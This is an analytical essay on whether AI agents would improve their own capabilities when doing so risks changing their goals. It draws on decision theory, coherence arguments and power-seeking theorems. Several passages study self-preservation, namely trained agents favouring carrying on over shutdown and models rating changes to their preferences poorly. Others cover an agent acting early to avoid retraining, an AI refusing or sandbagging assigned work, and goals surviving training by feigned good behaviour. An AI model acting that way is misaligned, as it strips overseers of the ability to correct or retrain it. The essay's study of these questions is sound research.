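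Faster hardware is safer still, and Salib calls it a relatively limited and low-risk form of self-improvement. He says it might require the AI to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice, though an agent with money could rent computing power instead. He also thinks that a great increase in speed could give an AI new priorities, because it would face different opportunity costs and find the outside world very slow. But a faster agent can change its methods without changing its final goals, just as a courier who buys a van and stops taking the footpath still wants to deliver parcels.

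Ordinary tools and resources don't change an agent's goals, so Salib's argument is a reason to prefer them to retraining. Suppose a tool has the same chance of working as the training and would improve the agent's skill just as much, but costs 15 units instead of 10. The tool is worth 45, and training is worth 50 − 40d. The agent should buy the tool if d is above 0.125 and train if d is below that, so it should try to improve its skill whatever the value of d. The risk of goal change would at most change how this agent tries to improve, which should do little to reassure anyone worried about how capable it might become.

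### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI refrains from improving itself also depends on what else it can do. Salib considers three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved version might have different goals, and aligning that version with its present goals. An AI could gain these abilities in six different orders.

| Order | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger to people |
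|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then stops until it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

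The ratings are a little hard to reconcile. In each of the last three orders, the AI can already align a successor by the time it can build one, so it has no reason to wait. Yet Salib rates the danger as low in one and high in the other two.

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because the easiest ability should come first. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must understand this and be able to do advanced machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still, since most ways of building a more capable system would not produce an aligned one. He adds that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human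 ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

Salib adds that alignment would be likely to come before self-improvement only if alignment were the easier problem. In that case, people would probably solve it soon too. This is a reason for optimism about people's chances, but it doesn't show that an AI would refrain from improving itself.

The prediction also requires an AI to stop as soon as it sees any risk and wait until it has solved alignment. If the agent in the training example could reduce d from 0.4 to 0.1, training would be worth 46 and it should go ahead without waiting for a full solution. So even an AI that understands the danger perfectly may only need a partial solution, especially if it can test the result or improve in small steps.

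Some AIs might improve themselves without considering the risk. Karpathy's agent kept the changes that improved a score. This kind of search requires no understanding of goals, and an AI could apply it to its own program. Salib accepts that people might improve AI using systems that are unaware of their situation, and calls this a serious danger. He leaves such systems out because he is answering an argument about rational agents that pursue goals.

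An AI might also find some goals easier to pass on than others. For example, it could more easily check whether a successor still counts paper clips correctly than whether it still understands friendship. If so, the fear of goal change would restrain AIs with complicated, humanlike values more than single-minded ones. However, a single-minded AI has this advantage only if its goal is simple and it can locate and copy that goal. A learned agent with a simple objective function might still have complicated goals, for the reasons Salib gives. And even if an AI can ensure that its successors share its goals, those goals may not be good for people.

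Developers may also order the improvement, as METR did when it told its agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun. An AI that objected to such work could refuse or do it badly, but many agents would have no reason to object. If an agent's only goal is to finish its assigned task, and that task is to train a better model, it achieves its goal once the model is ready, even if the new model has different goals. Salib's argument therefore applies mainly to agents whose goals extend well beyond the improvement.

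### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

All of this assumes that an agent counts a change in its goals as a loss. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) analyzes this formally for an agent that judges every possible change to itself by its present utility function and makes only those changes that strictly increase expected utility. Such an agent never chooses to alter its utility function, because a version of itself with different goals could at best do equally well by its present standards.

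*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses two models. In the first, an agent's actions can also replace its policy, but its utility function and beliefs stay the same. In the second, its actions can replace its utility function, which indirectly changes its policy. The consequences are mostly similar, but one problem occurs only in the second model. An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will have then, which the paper calls a hedonistic agent, has reason to give itself goals that are easy to satisfy.

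The training example shows how much this matters. Suppose the changed agent would be certain to achieve its new goal, and that achieving it would be worth 100 by the new standard. A hedonistic agent would value training at 50 + 10d, so a higher chance of goal change would make training more attractive. An agent that judges by its present goals would still value training at 50 − 40d.

An agent that judges actions by its present goals must also foresee which actions will change those goals, or it can lose them by accident. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* includes a similar condition in its informal version of the argument, which concerns an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function and is intelligent enough to predict when an action would alter that function.

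These results don't rule out an agent risking its goals to gain skill. In the 2016 models, the agent chooses exactly which policy or utility function it will have next, so it never has to accept an unwanted goal to get a useful improvement. Salib's AI can't choose so precisely, because training that makes it more capable may also change what it values. An agent that would never deliberately change its goals could still accept a 10% chance of losing them in return for better skills.

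Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when the agent isn't perfectly rational. Their agent gets between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and discounts later utility by a factor of γ per step, so its total can be at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. They consider four flaws. The agent may make slightly suboptimal choices, or be slightly wrong about what people value, how its environment works, or how much to discount the future.

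Only the first flaw can become worse through self-modification. If each choice can be worse than the best one by up to ε, the most the agent can lose, measured from step t onward, is

the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01, grows to 0.1 by step 23 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts future utility. Losing everything 66 steps from now lowers its present utility by less than 0.01, so an agent that overlooks errors of that size might adopt a change that eventually ruins it. An agent that couldn't modify itself would choose afresh at step 67 and still come within 0.01 of the best choice. A more patient agent is safer for longer. With γ = 0.99, the loss takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

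Mistaken knowledge can also reduce an agent's utility, but the possible loss is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. If γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 when its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01, and can lose about 1.65 when its beliefs are wrong by the same amount. These losses don't grow, because the agent keeps making the best choices according to its nearly correct knowledge.

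Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases, and don't claim that every slightly irrational agent will deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that nobody can correct it, and that it neither likes nor dislikes modification for its own sake. They also assume that self-modification has no direct effect on the environment. Some of these assumptions make the problem look worse than it would be for an agent that can change only a few settings under supervision. But the result still weakens the claim that rational agents preserve their goals, because real agents are only approximately rational. An agent may intend to keep its goals and still lose them through an error too small for it to care about.

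*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) finds that when a system that learns from data can change its own design, changes that increase utility can make it worse at learning. If there is no limit to how complex its models can become, the system can reach models that fit even the accidents in the data it has seen and then perform badly on new cases. The usual guarantees that learning will work hold only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of every model the system could reach. This problem can arise even if the agent's goals stay the same, so an agent that had solved Salib's problem would still have to check that an apparent improvement was real.

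### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

The formal models assume that a rational agent judges the future by its present goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires the agent to keep those goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines this kind of rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. The paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it hasn't yet failed before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

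The argument resembles one side of an older debate about instrumental reason. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way, 2010) argues that rationality requires a person either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. Someone who plans to run a marathon but won't train can satisfy this requirement by starting to train or by giving up the marathon.

On the online forum LessWrong, one critic of the timing argument adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. According to the timing argument, she is never instrumentally irrational if she doesn't press the button, because by the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replied that she is irrational on the first day, because she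 still wants a blue wall then and doesn't do something necessary to get it.

Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They accept that depriving oneself of the means to a goal is normally irrational, but they make an exception when the means given up is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails at a goal while it has that goal. The critic answered that instrumental irrationality means failing to take the necessary means to a goal, and that Marian fails to take them on the first day, whatever happens later.

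The critic seems right if having a goal means wanting a certain outcome. Marian wants the wall to be blue, and losing that desire wouldn't make it blue. The exception makes more sense if she wants never to fail at a goal she has at the time, but that is an unusual thing to want. An agent with only that aim would find changing its goals strangely attractive. In the training example, acting now leads to failure 60% of the time. Training leads to failure 40% of the time if it never changes the agent's goals, but only 30% of the time if successful training always changes them, because the agent then no longer counts missing its old goal as a failure. The agent could avoid failure altogether by abandoning its goal immediately.

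Southan would reject this description of his argument. In the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that keeping a goal usually is instrumentally rational, and that the paper claims only that abandoning it isn't irrational. He added that the argument doesn't predict what an agent will do. Another commenter suggested that developers might build AIs that judge the whole future by their present values. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes something about how people will build AIs, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to very different kinds of minds.

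Agents with more than one goal raise a separate difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that something may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its final goals as a whole. The paper makes this point about survival, but the point applies equally to goal preservation. If Marian also wanted to spend more time with her children, losing the desire to paint might be good by her present standards. She could then have a reason to leave the button alone even if the critic is right about means and ends.

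If the timing argument is correct, instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent to train when d is above 0.25, which would remove one obstacle to self-improvement. Salib's AI might still avoid the risk because of what it cares about, but we couldn't infer this just from its being rational and having a goal. Gallow's finding that agents with random desires are biased towards keeping them would still hold, since it concerns how often such agents would prefer to keep their desires.

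The same reasoning weakens the case for self-improvement. Suppose training is the only way for an agent to achieve a goal. If the agent can satisfy the requirements of rationality by giving up the goal instead, it has to train only if it is going to keep the goal. So anyone who accepts the timing argument needs to know how firmly an agent holds its goals before predicting that it will avoid a risky improvement or seek a useful one.

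## Learned agents whose preferences are not fixed

An agent's goals can also change for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. Developers may retrain it during a long project, or rewording its instructions may change what it chooses. This matters most for learned agents, whose dispositions come from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

Backward induction can misdescribe such an agent because it uses one utility function throughout. In the training example, success was worth 100 both when the agent decided whether to train and when it attempted the task. If the agent wants something else by the time it attempts the task, backward induction gets that second choice wrong, which can also make it wrong about whether the agent trains. The method also fails if the agent can't rank its options at some point in the tree, because no option there is best.

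### Wanting something else after training

Suppose the agent expects, with probability s, to want something else by the time it can use its training, and by its present standards the result would then be worth 0. An attempt after training is worth 60 on average, so the plan to train is worth

60 × (1 − s) − 10 = 50 − 60s.

Acting now is worth 40, so training is better only if s is below 1/6. The limit was 1/4 when only successful training could change the agent's preferences. It is lower here because the agent can lose interest in the task even if the training fails.

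Having more tasks now favors training first much more than it did before. Suppose the agent has ten tasks worth 100 each, and its preferences may shift once it has either trained or finished the first task. If they shift, an agent that started work at once loses the other nine tasks anyway, so training first is better as long as s is below about 0.79. When training itself caused the change, this limit on s could never reach 0.5, because the agent could protect all its tasks by not training.

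An agent's response to a possible shift in its preferences depends on how it plans. A short-sighted agent assumes that its preferences won't change. A sophisticated agent takes the possible shift into account, while a resolute agent attempts the original task even if it no longer wants to. The table gives each agent's choice and the value of that choice by the agent's original preferences.

| Agent | If s is 0.1 | If s is 0.5 |
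|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Trains, 44 | Trains, 20 |
| Sophisticated | Trains, 44 | Acts now, 40 |
| Resolute | Trains, 50 | Trains, 50 |

The short-sighted and resolute agents both start training at every value of s, so we couldn't tell them apart from their first choice. A sophisticated agent might bind its later self, perhaps by setting up a program that attempts the task as soon as training ends. It should be willing to give up as many as 6 units for such a program when s is 0.1, and as many as 10 when s is 1/6 or more. Unstable preferences can therefore make an agent less interested in improving its skills and more interested in tools for holding itself to a plan.

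Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to be resolute. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma 2017) describes someone who wants to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break and then go back to work. She knows that after one episode she will want another. If she is sophisticated, she watches nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none. It seems she would do better to resolve to stop after one episode and keep to that plan.

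Thoma objects that this isn't better by all of the viewer's standards, because after the first episode she thinks the best plan is to watch two. If her preferences at each moment determine what is rational for her, no plan is best throughout. But if a passing temptation misrepresents what she really cares about, she has an ordinary reason to ignore it. The same distinction applies to learned agents. If an agent's choice flips because someone listed the options in a different order, it probably hasn't acquired a new goal, and it has good reason to stick to its plan. If developers have retrained it to want something else, it has no obvious reason to follow its old plan.

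Some agents might not mind a shift. An assistant whose only goal is to do whatever its user asks next constantly expects new tasks, and it can value general skills as much as it would if it knew those tasks in advance. A high s would discourage it only from acquiring skills that are useful for a single task.

### Options an agent cannot rank

An agent may have no settled preference between training and acting now. It could be indifferent, meaning that the two are equally good by its standards. Or its preferences could be incomplete, so that it neither ranks the two nor treats them as equally good. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes these cases by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding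 album might still be unable to choose if the egg came with a dollar.

Reducing the resources that self-improvement requires need not lead an agent to do more of it. If an agent is indifferent between training and not training, any reduction makes it prefer to train. But an agent with incomplete preferences may still not rank the two options, even if the resources required fall from 10 units to 5.

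Suppose training takes 10 hours on a computer that other people also need. The agent cares about its task and about those people, but it has no exact rate for trading one against the other. An hour of their time could count for anything from 0.5 to 5 units, and the agent prefers an option only if it is better at every rate in that range. The expected benefit of training is 20 units, as before. Ten hours could count for 5 to 50 units, so the agent has no preference. Even if training took five hours, which could count for 2.5 to 25 units, the agent would have no preference. It prefers training only if that takes less than 4 hours, and acting now only if training takes more than 40.

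The single break-even cost is now a wide range. Within that range, expected utility doesn't determine what the agent will do, so something else must, such as habit, a default setting or the order in which the options come up. Training could make the agent follow any of these consistently. A developer who saw the agent always act at once, without training first, might conclude that it dislikes training when it has no preference either way.

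### Whether the threat of exploitation produces expected utility maximisers

If capable agents were bound to lose these gaps and shifts, the earlier calculations would describe them well enough. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the best-known argument that they would lose them. It extends Omohundro's point about travelling in circles to trade-offs between goods. Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and an orange. She has lost 3 apples for nothing because she valued an orange at 4 apples in the first trade and at only 2 or 3 in the others.

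Alice followed what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, because another strategy would have given her more of one fruit and no less of the other. He argues that an agent that avoids such strategies must behave as if it gave everything a consistent value and multiplied values by probabilities, though it need not represent any numbers internally. He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but thinks a powerful AI's mistakes might be too subtle for people to see, and if so, we may as well treat it as coherent.

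Thornley replies that no theorem establishes this. People usually cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness, which rules out unranked options. That theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Other results do, but some concern only an agent's beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete.

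The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which describe a series of trades that would drain an agent whose preferences violate some condition. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson requires that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. In the shared-computer case, the argument for completeness starts with an agent that has an offer of training for 5 hours. It can give up that offer to act at once, but before it acts, it will get an offer of the same training for 10 hours. It ranks neither offer against acting at once, so it may give up the first and then accept the second, spending 10 hours on training it could have had for 5.

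The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid every trap of this kind by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has turned down training at 5 hours then refuses it at 10 and acts at once. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason by backward induction. Such an agent gives up an option only if a later one is no worse, and anything it likes better than that later option must also be no worse than the one it gave up.

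Someone on Yudkowsky's side could answer that an agent with this policy fills in the gaps in its preferences as it makes choices, until it looks like an agent with complete preferences. That may be true, but the order of the offers would determine how the gaps were filled. Two identical agents could treat self-improvement differently because one had turned down an early offer of training that required few resources. To predict either agent's behaviour, we would need to know its history as well as its goals.

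Thoma makes a broader objection in her thesis, *Advice for the Steady* (2017). She grants that losing something for nothing is usually irrational, but argues that an agent can avoid the loss without making its preferences consistent. It could act against them at the crucial moment or change them temporarily. She concludes that the standard requirements on preferences apply only to agents that want their choices to be stable over time and across situations. Developers have commercial reasons to want predictable products, so training may well push agents towards stability. That pressure would come from customers and apply only to the kinds of choices they notice.

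According to Harris's summary, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects all three steps of the argument: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of an agent that did so. The second step can fail even for agents that rank everything. An agent that will pay a penny to reduce any risk of disaster, however small, isn't maximising expected utility in the standard sense, but it never suffers a guaranteed loss. Tarsney, whose theorems assume expected utility maximisation, calls this a substantive assumption and also doubts that optimisation would eliminate agents that violate it.

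On prediction, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history highest. An agent that never improves itself might be coherent and value staying as it is. Yudkowsky would accept this, since he says coherence doesn't determine what an agent values.

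Thornley seems right that the theorems don't prove what people have claimed, and Yudkowsky seems right that an agent has a reason to change if it keeps losing things it wants. The expected utility calculations in the training example apply most reliably to agents that already have a definite goal and a definite trade-off between that goal and effort. Exploitation gives other agents a reason to avoid some bad sequences of choices, but that falls far short of a reason to adopt the calculation.

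### What developers' training selects for

A learned agent may improve its capabilities, or fail to, without weighing the decision. Suppose developers train an agent on tasks where it can build a tool before acting, with the same odds as in the training example. They give it 100 points for success and deduct 10 for the effort of building. Building first earns 50 points on average and acting at once earns 40, so training should strengthen the habit of building. If the developers also deduct 15 points for the computing time that building uses, building first earns only 35, and training should strengthen the habit of acting at once. Either habit could persist after release, when the agent is no longer scored and the tool may be worth much more or much less.

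Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* looks for general tendencies in what training produces. It treats any decision procedure, including a whole training process, as taking settings, such as a reward function, and producing behaviour. The procedure is retargetable from result A to result B if, whenever the settings lead to A, rearranging them can lead to B instead. If every setting that leads to A has n such rearrangements, and these are all distinct, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A. This does not require the agent to be optimal, or even to maximise anything.

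The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. Developers could choose how many points each item is worth. Under some point schemes, a learning algorithm that can explore several rooms will stay in the first one, but swapping the point values of keys and swords can make it leave to find a sword. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room under any such scheme, so its training is not retargetable in this way.

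Rewards can't strengthen a behaviour that the agent never tries, so a weak agent may show no interest in building tools simply because it never discovers that they help. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and hence more likely to produce agents that seek power. But they note that their result may not apply if a system's decisions aren't retargetable, and that it is less worrying if only the system's immediate actions are retargetable and not the final outcomes. The result would predict tool-building only if a tool let the agent reach many outcomes that it otherwise couldn't, and developers were about as likely to reward one outcome as another.

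Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that are compatible with training, meaning goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

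They then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose shutting down is best for some compatible goal. If the agent is patient enough, the shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any state it could keep returning to, because it would collect the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of these states makes carrying on the better choice. The goal stays compatible with training after the swap because the agent never visited either state in training. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on, which is at least 80% when n is four.

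The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, and that rewards are never negative. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar call these assumptions simplifications and hope that others will relax them.

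Two of these assumptions make it hard to extend the result from avoiding shutdown to giving something up to become more capable. An agent with a high enough discount factor hardly minds delay, so the time it spends on improvement barely counts against improving. And agents often encounter tools, money and computing power in training, so developers' rewards can directly shape how the agent treats them. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that encounters an unfamiliar kind of resource after release.

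*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for a selection effect that doesn't depend on random goals. An agent with broad, unintended goals might behave well in training because it expects supervisors to penalise it otherwise. Good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the goals that led to the behaviour. However, an agent that behaved well because it shared its supervisors' goals would earn the same reward. The argument explains how power-seeking goals could survive training once they exist, but it doesn't give a reason to think they would arise more easily than harmless ones.

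### How consistent language models' preferences are

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. It used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The study showed 18 open-source and five proprietary models two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, to be answered with a single letter. Asking repeatedly, with the options in both orders, gave the probability that a model would choose each one.

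They then fitted a model in which each option has an average utility μ and some random variation around it, with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If training has an average utility of 50, acting now has 40, and both have a standard deviation of 10, an agent would choose training about 76% of the time. If training became 5 units cheaper, this would rise to 86%.

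The answers of more capable models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They also tested for circular preferences, the kind Omohundro warned about. Answering by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The utility that larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for instance by judging who might win an election.

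These results count against the idea that language models' preferences are noise. They are less informative about completeness. Larger models gave more confident answers across different versions of a question, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign of completeness. But a model that must answer with one letter has no way to indicate that it has no ranking, and it may choose between unranked options by a consistent habit. Thornley's test would be more informative. Researchers could find a pair on which a model is evenly split, improve one option slightly and see whether the model's answers change.

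The models' other answers also did not always match their preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's answers to the paired questions implied that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others, although it may deny this if asked directly. So the answers depend on the kind of question, and none of these questions required a model to give anything up. All the models were available by February 2025, well before the far more capable agents of late 2026.

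Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value things as means to an end, using 20 scenarios in which either of two starting points could lead to a good or a bad outcome. For example, one starting point might give a 70% chance of the good outcome and the other 20%. Larger models valued the starting points more consistently with their likely outcomes. The effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, so the models weren't just attracted to the descriptions. In Thorstad's terms, this supports the claim that models recognise what would help with a goal, but not the claim that they would give something up to get it.

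More capable models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. This similarity fits poorly with any theorem in which goals are drawn at random. If training picked independently from a wide range of compatible goals, separately trained models should disagree about questions that training left open. It is unclear how far their agreement extends to unfamiliar situations, but it makes a population of agents more likely to share one attitude to self-improvement, whatever that attitude is.

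Models' preferences may also shift because of how they discount delayed rewards. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. After they excluded models with inconsistent answers, a hyperbolic curve fitted the results better than an exponential one for GPT-4o, and increasingly so for larger models. In exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay, as it did for the agent whose factor was 0.9. In hyperbolic discounting, that fraction is much larger when the reward is close.

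This kind of discounting can reverse a plan to train. Suppose an agent divides the value of a result by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Four steps from now, it can either attempt a task for a result worth 40, or train for one step first and then get a result worth 60. It now values attempting the task without training at 40/5 = 8 and training first at 60/6 = 10, so it plans to train. Four steps later, the values are 40 and 60/2 = 30, so it skips the training. An agent like this could keep intending to improve itself and never do so. Mazeika and colleagues asked about all the delays at once, so they found the kind of discounting that leads to reversals but did not observe a reversal.

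Researchers have found that further training can change a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles based on United States census data, and trained a model to match the assembly's choices. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to situations outside the training data. Developers could change a model's attitude to acquiring resources in the same way, even if its preferences had been perfectly consistent before.

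Larger models seem to dislike the prospect of having their preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had flipped, and larger models showed a stronger tendency to give lower ratings to more severe flips. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models resisting such changes. But an agent that judges the future by its present preferences has a reason to use the abilities it already has if it expects to be retrained. If the agent in the training example thinks there is a one-in-five chance that developers will change its goal before it can use what it has learned, training is worth only 38, so it should act now.

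## When the agent does not know whether improvement will work

The agent in the training example knew that its training had a 50% chance of working. An agent with an unfamiliar tool or a new training method may have little idea what that chance, q, is. If training still uses up 10 units and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% when it works, its expected gain over acting now is 40q − 10 units, which is positive if q is above 0.25.

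### What a small experiment is worth

Suppose q is either 0.1 or 0.6, and the agent thinks these equally likely. The average is 0.35, so training without first learning which is true gains 4 units on average. If the agent has only one chance to train and can't learn anything first, it can decide whether to train from the average alone.

Now suppose the agent can first run a pilot, a small trial that reveals q but lowers its payoff by 2 units. If q is 0.6, the agent trains and gains 14. If q is 0.1, training would lose 6, so the agent acts now and gains nothing. The average gain is 7, or 5 after subtracting the 2 units for the pilot, compared with 4 from training without the pilot. The value of the information is 3, the difference between 7 and 4, so the agent should run the pilot if doing so lowers its payoff by no more than 3. The earlier agent that waited to learn its goal's value gained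 in the same way.

The value of the information also depends on what the training costs.

| Cost of training | Best gain without learning q | Gain after learning q | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 14 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 18 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training costs less than 4, the agent should train whatever q is, and if it costs more than 24, the agent should never train. Learning q is worth most when training costs 14, the point at which an agent that can't learn q is indifferent between training and not training. A pilot can make training either less or more likely. When training costs 10, a pilot stops the agent from training half the time. When training costs 18, the agent wouldn't train without a pilot. A pilot costing 2 is still worth running, and it leads the agent to train half the time.

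Real trials rarely reveal q exactly. Suppose the agent can try only a short exercise, which goes well with the same probability q as the full training. If it goes badly, the agent's average estimate of q falls from 0.35 to about 0.254 by Bayes' rule. That is still above 0.25, so the agent would train whatever the result, and the exercise is worth nothing. Two exercises are worth about 1.3 units, because if both go badly the estimate drops to 0.18 and the agent acts now. An experiment can therefore be too small to be worth running even when a larger one would be useful.

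The agent also learns from a full round of training. If the first round fails, its estimate is again about 0.254, so it should try once more. After a second failure it should stop, whereas when it knew that q was 0.5, it had reason to keep training until it succeeded.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under standard conditions, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson with anticipating this result.

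The training example, with its original cost of 10, illustrates the proof.

| | If q is 0.1 | If q is 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Train | 34 | 54 | 44 |
| Best choice for each q | 40 | 54 | 47 |

An agent that decides without learning q has to choose one act for both columns, so it can expect at most 44. An agent that learns q first can choose the better act in each column, so it expects 47. In general,

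average of (value of the best act for each answer) ≥ value of the act with the best average.

No single act can do better in any column than the best act for that column, so the left side can't be smaller than the right. It is larger if some possible answer would change what the agent does, and equal if the same act is best whatever the answer.

The proof works for any utilities, so it supports the view that information is a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney lists information among the goals that people have proposed as convergent. But the theorem alone doesn't imply that agents will be inquisitive, because most facts wouldn't change an agent's decision, and the agent has no reason to prefer learning those facts to ignoring them.

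Good's result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* relies on several conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three: the agent's acts must not affect how likely the possible states of the world are, its choices must be consistent over time, and its initial probabilities must obey the standard rules. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives four cases where free information does harm, including one where a reader learns the ending of a crime novel and no longer enjoys it. Bradley and Steele (2016) answer in *Can free evidence be bad?* that such information isn't really free, because it changes the value of the outcomes.

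Another of Schwarz's cases involves a reliable predictor who put $1 in a black box if she predicted that a person would look out of the window to see whether it was raining, and otherwise put $2 in a white box. The person thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, the person takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. After looking, the person is confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which beforehand was worth only $0.50 on average. This assumes causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause, and looking can't change what is already in the boxes. Gallow's Pay for Ignorance is a similar case for evidential decision theory.

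The consistency condition matters even when nobody is predicting the agent. Suppose the agent knows that bad news from a free pilot would make it give up the task. Running the pilot then has an expected value of 27, the average of 0 after bad news and 54 after good news, compared with 44 for training without the pilot. Ahmed and Salow conclude in *Don't Look Now* that the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Gathering information first is rational only when it is a way to do that.

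### When information or thinking is costly

Good's theorem doesn't apply when getting the information reduces the agent's payoff. The pilot isn't worth running if it lowers the payoff by more than 3 units, and delay alone can do that. If the pilot's only drawback is that it takes one time step, and the discount factor is 0.9, running it is worth 0.9 × 47 = 42.3, which is less than training without it.

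The theorem also doesn't cover thinking. Its proof assumes that the agent already knows everything that follows from its evidence, so further thought can't help. A real agent may have all the data it needs to estimate q but still have to do the calculation, which takes time and computing power. Deciding whether the calculation is worthwhile also takes thought, so at some point the agent has to rely on a habit or a rule of thumb.

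*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents built on five language models across five sets of tasks. Their average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as they followed more elaborate procedures for tracking their own uncertainty. That loss could be worth accepting if the estimates stop an agent from making serious mistakes, but an agent can't assume that estimating its chances of success won't lower its performance.

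### Judging by a range of probabilities

The agent may have no good reason to treat 0.1 and 0.6 as equally likely. It may know only that q is somewhere between them. Its probabilities are then imprecise, meaning that its beliefs are represented by a range instead of a single number. Training is worth anything from 34 to 54, while acting now is worth 40. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) points out that a range doesn't give a single ranking of the options, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing.

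| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the worst case | Training 34, acting now 40 | Act now |
| Judge by the midpoint | Training 44, acting now 40 | Train |
| Minimise the largest possible regret | Training could lose 6, acting now could miss 14 | Train |
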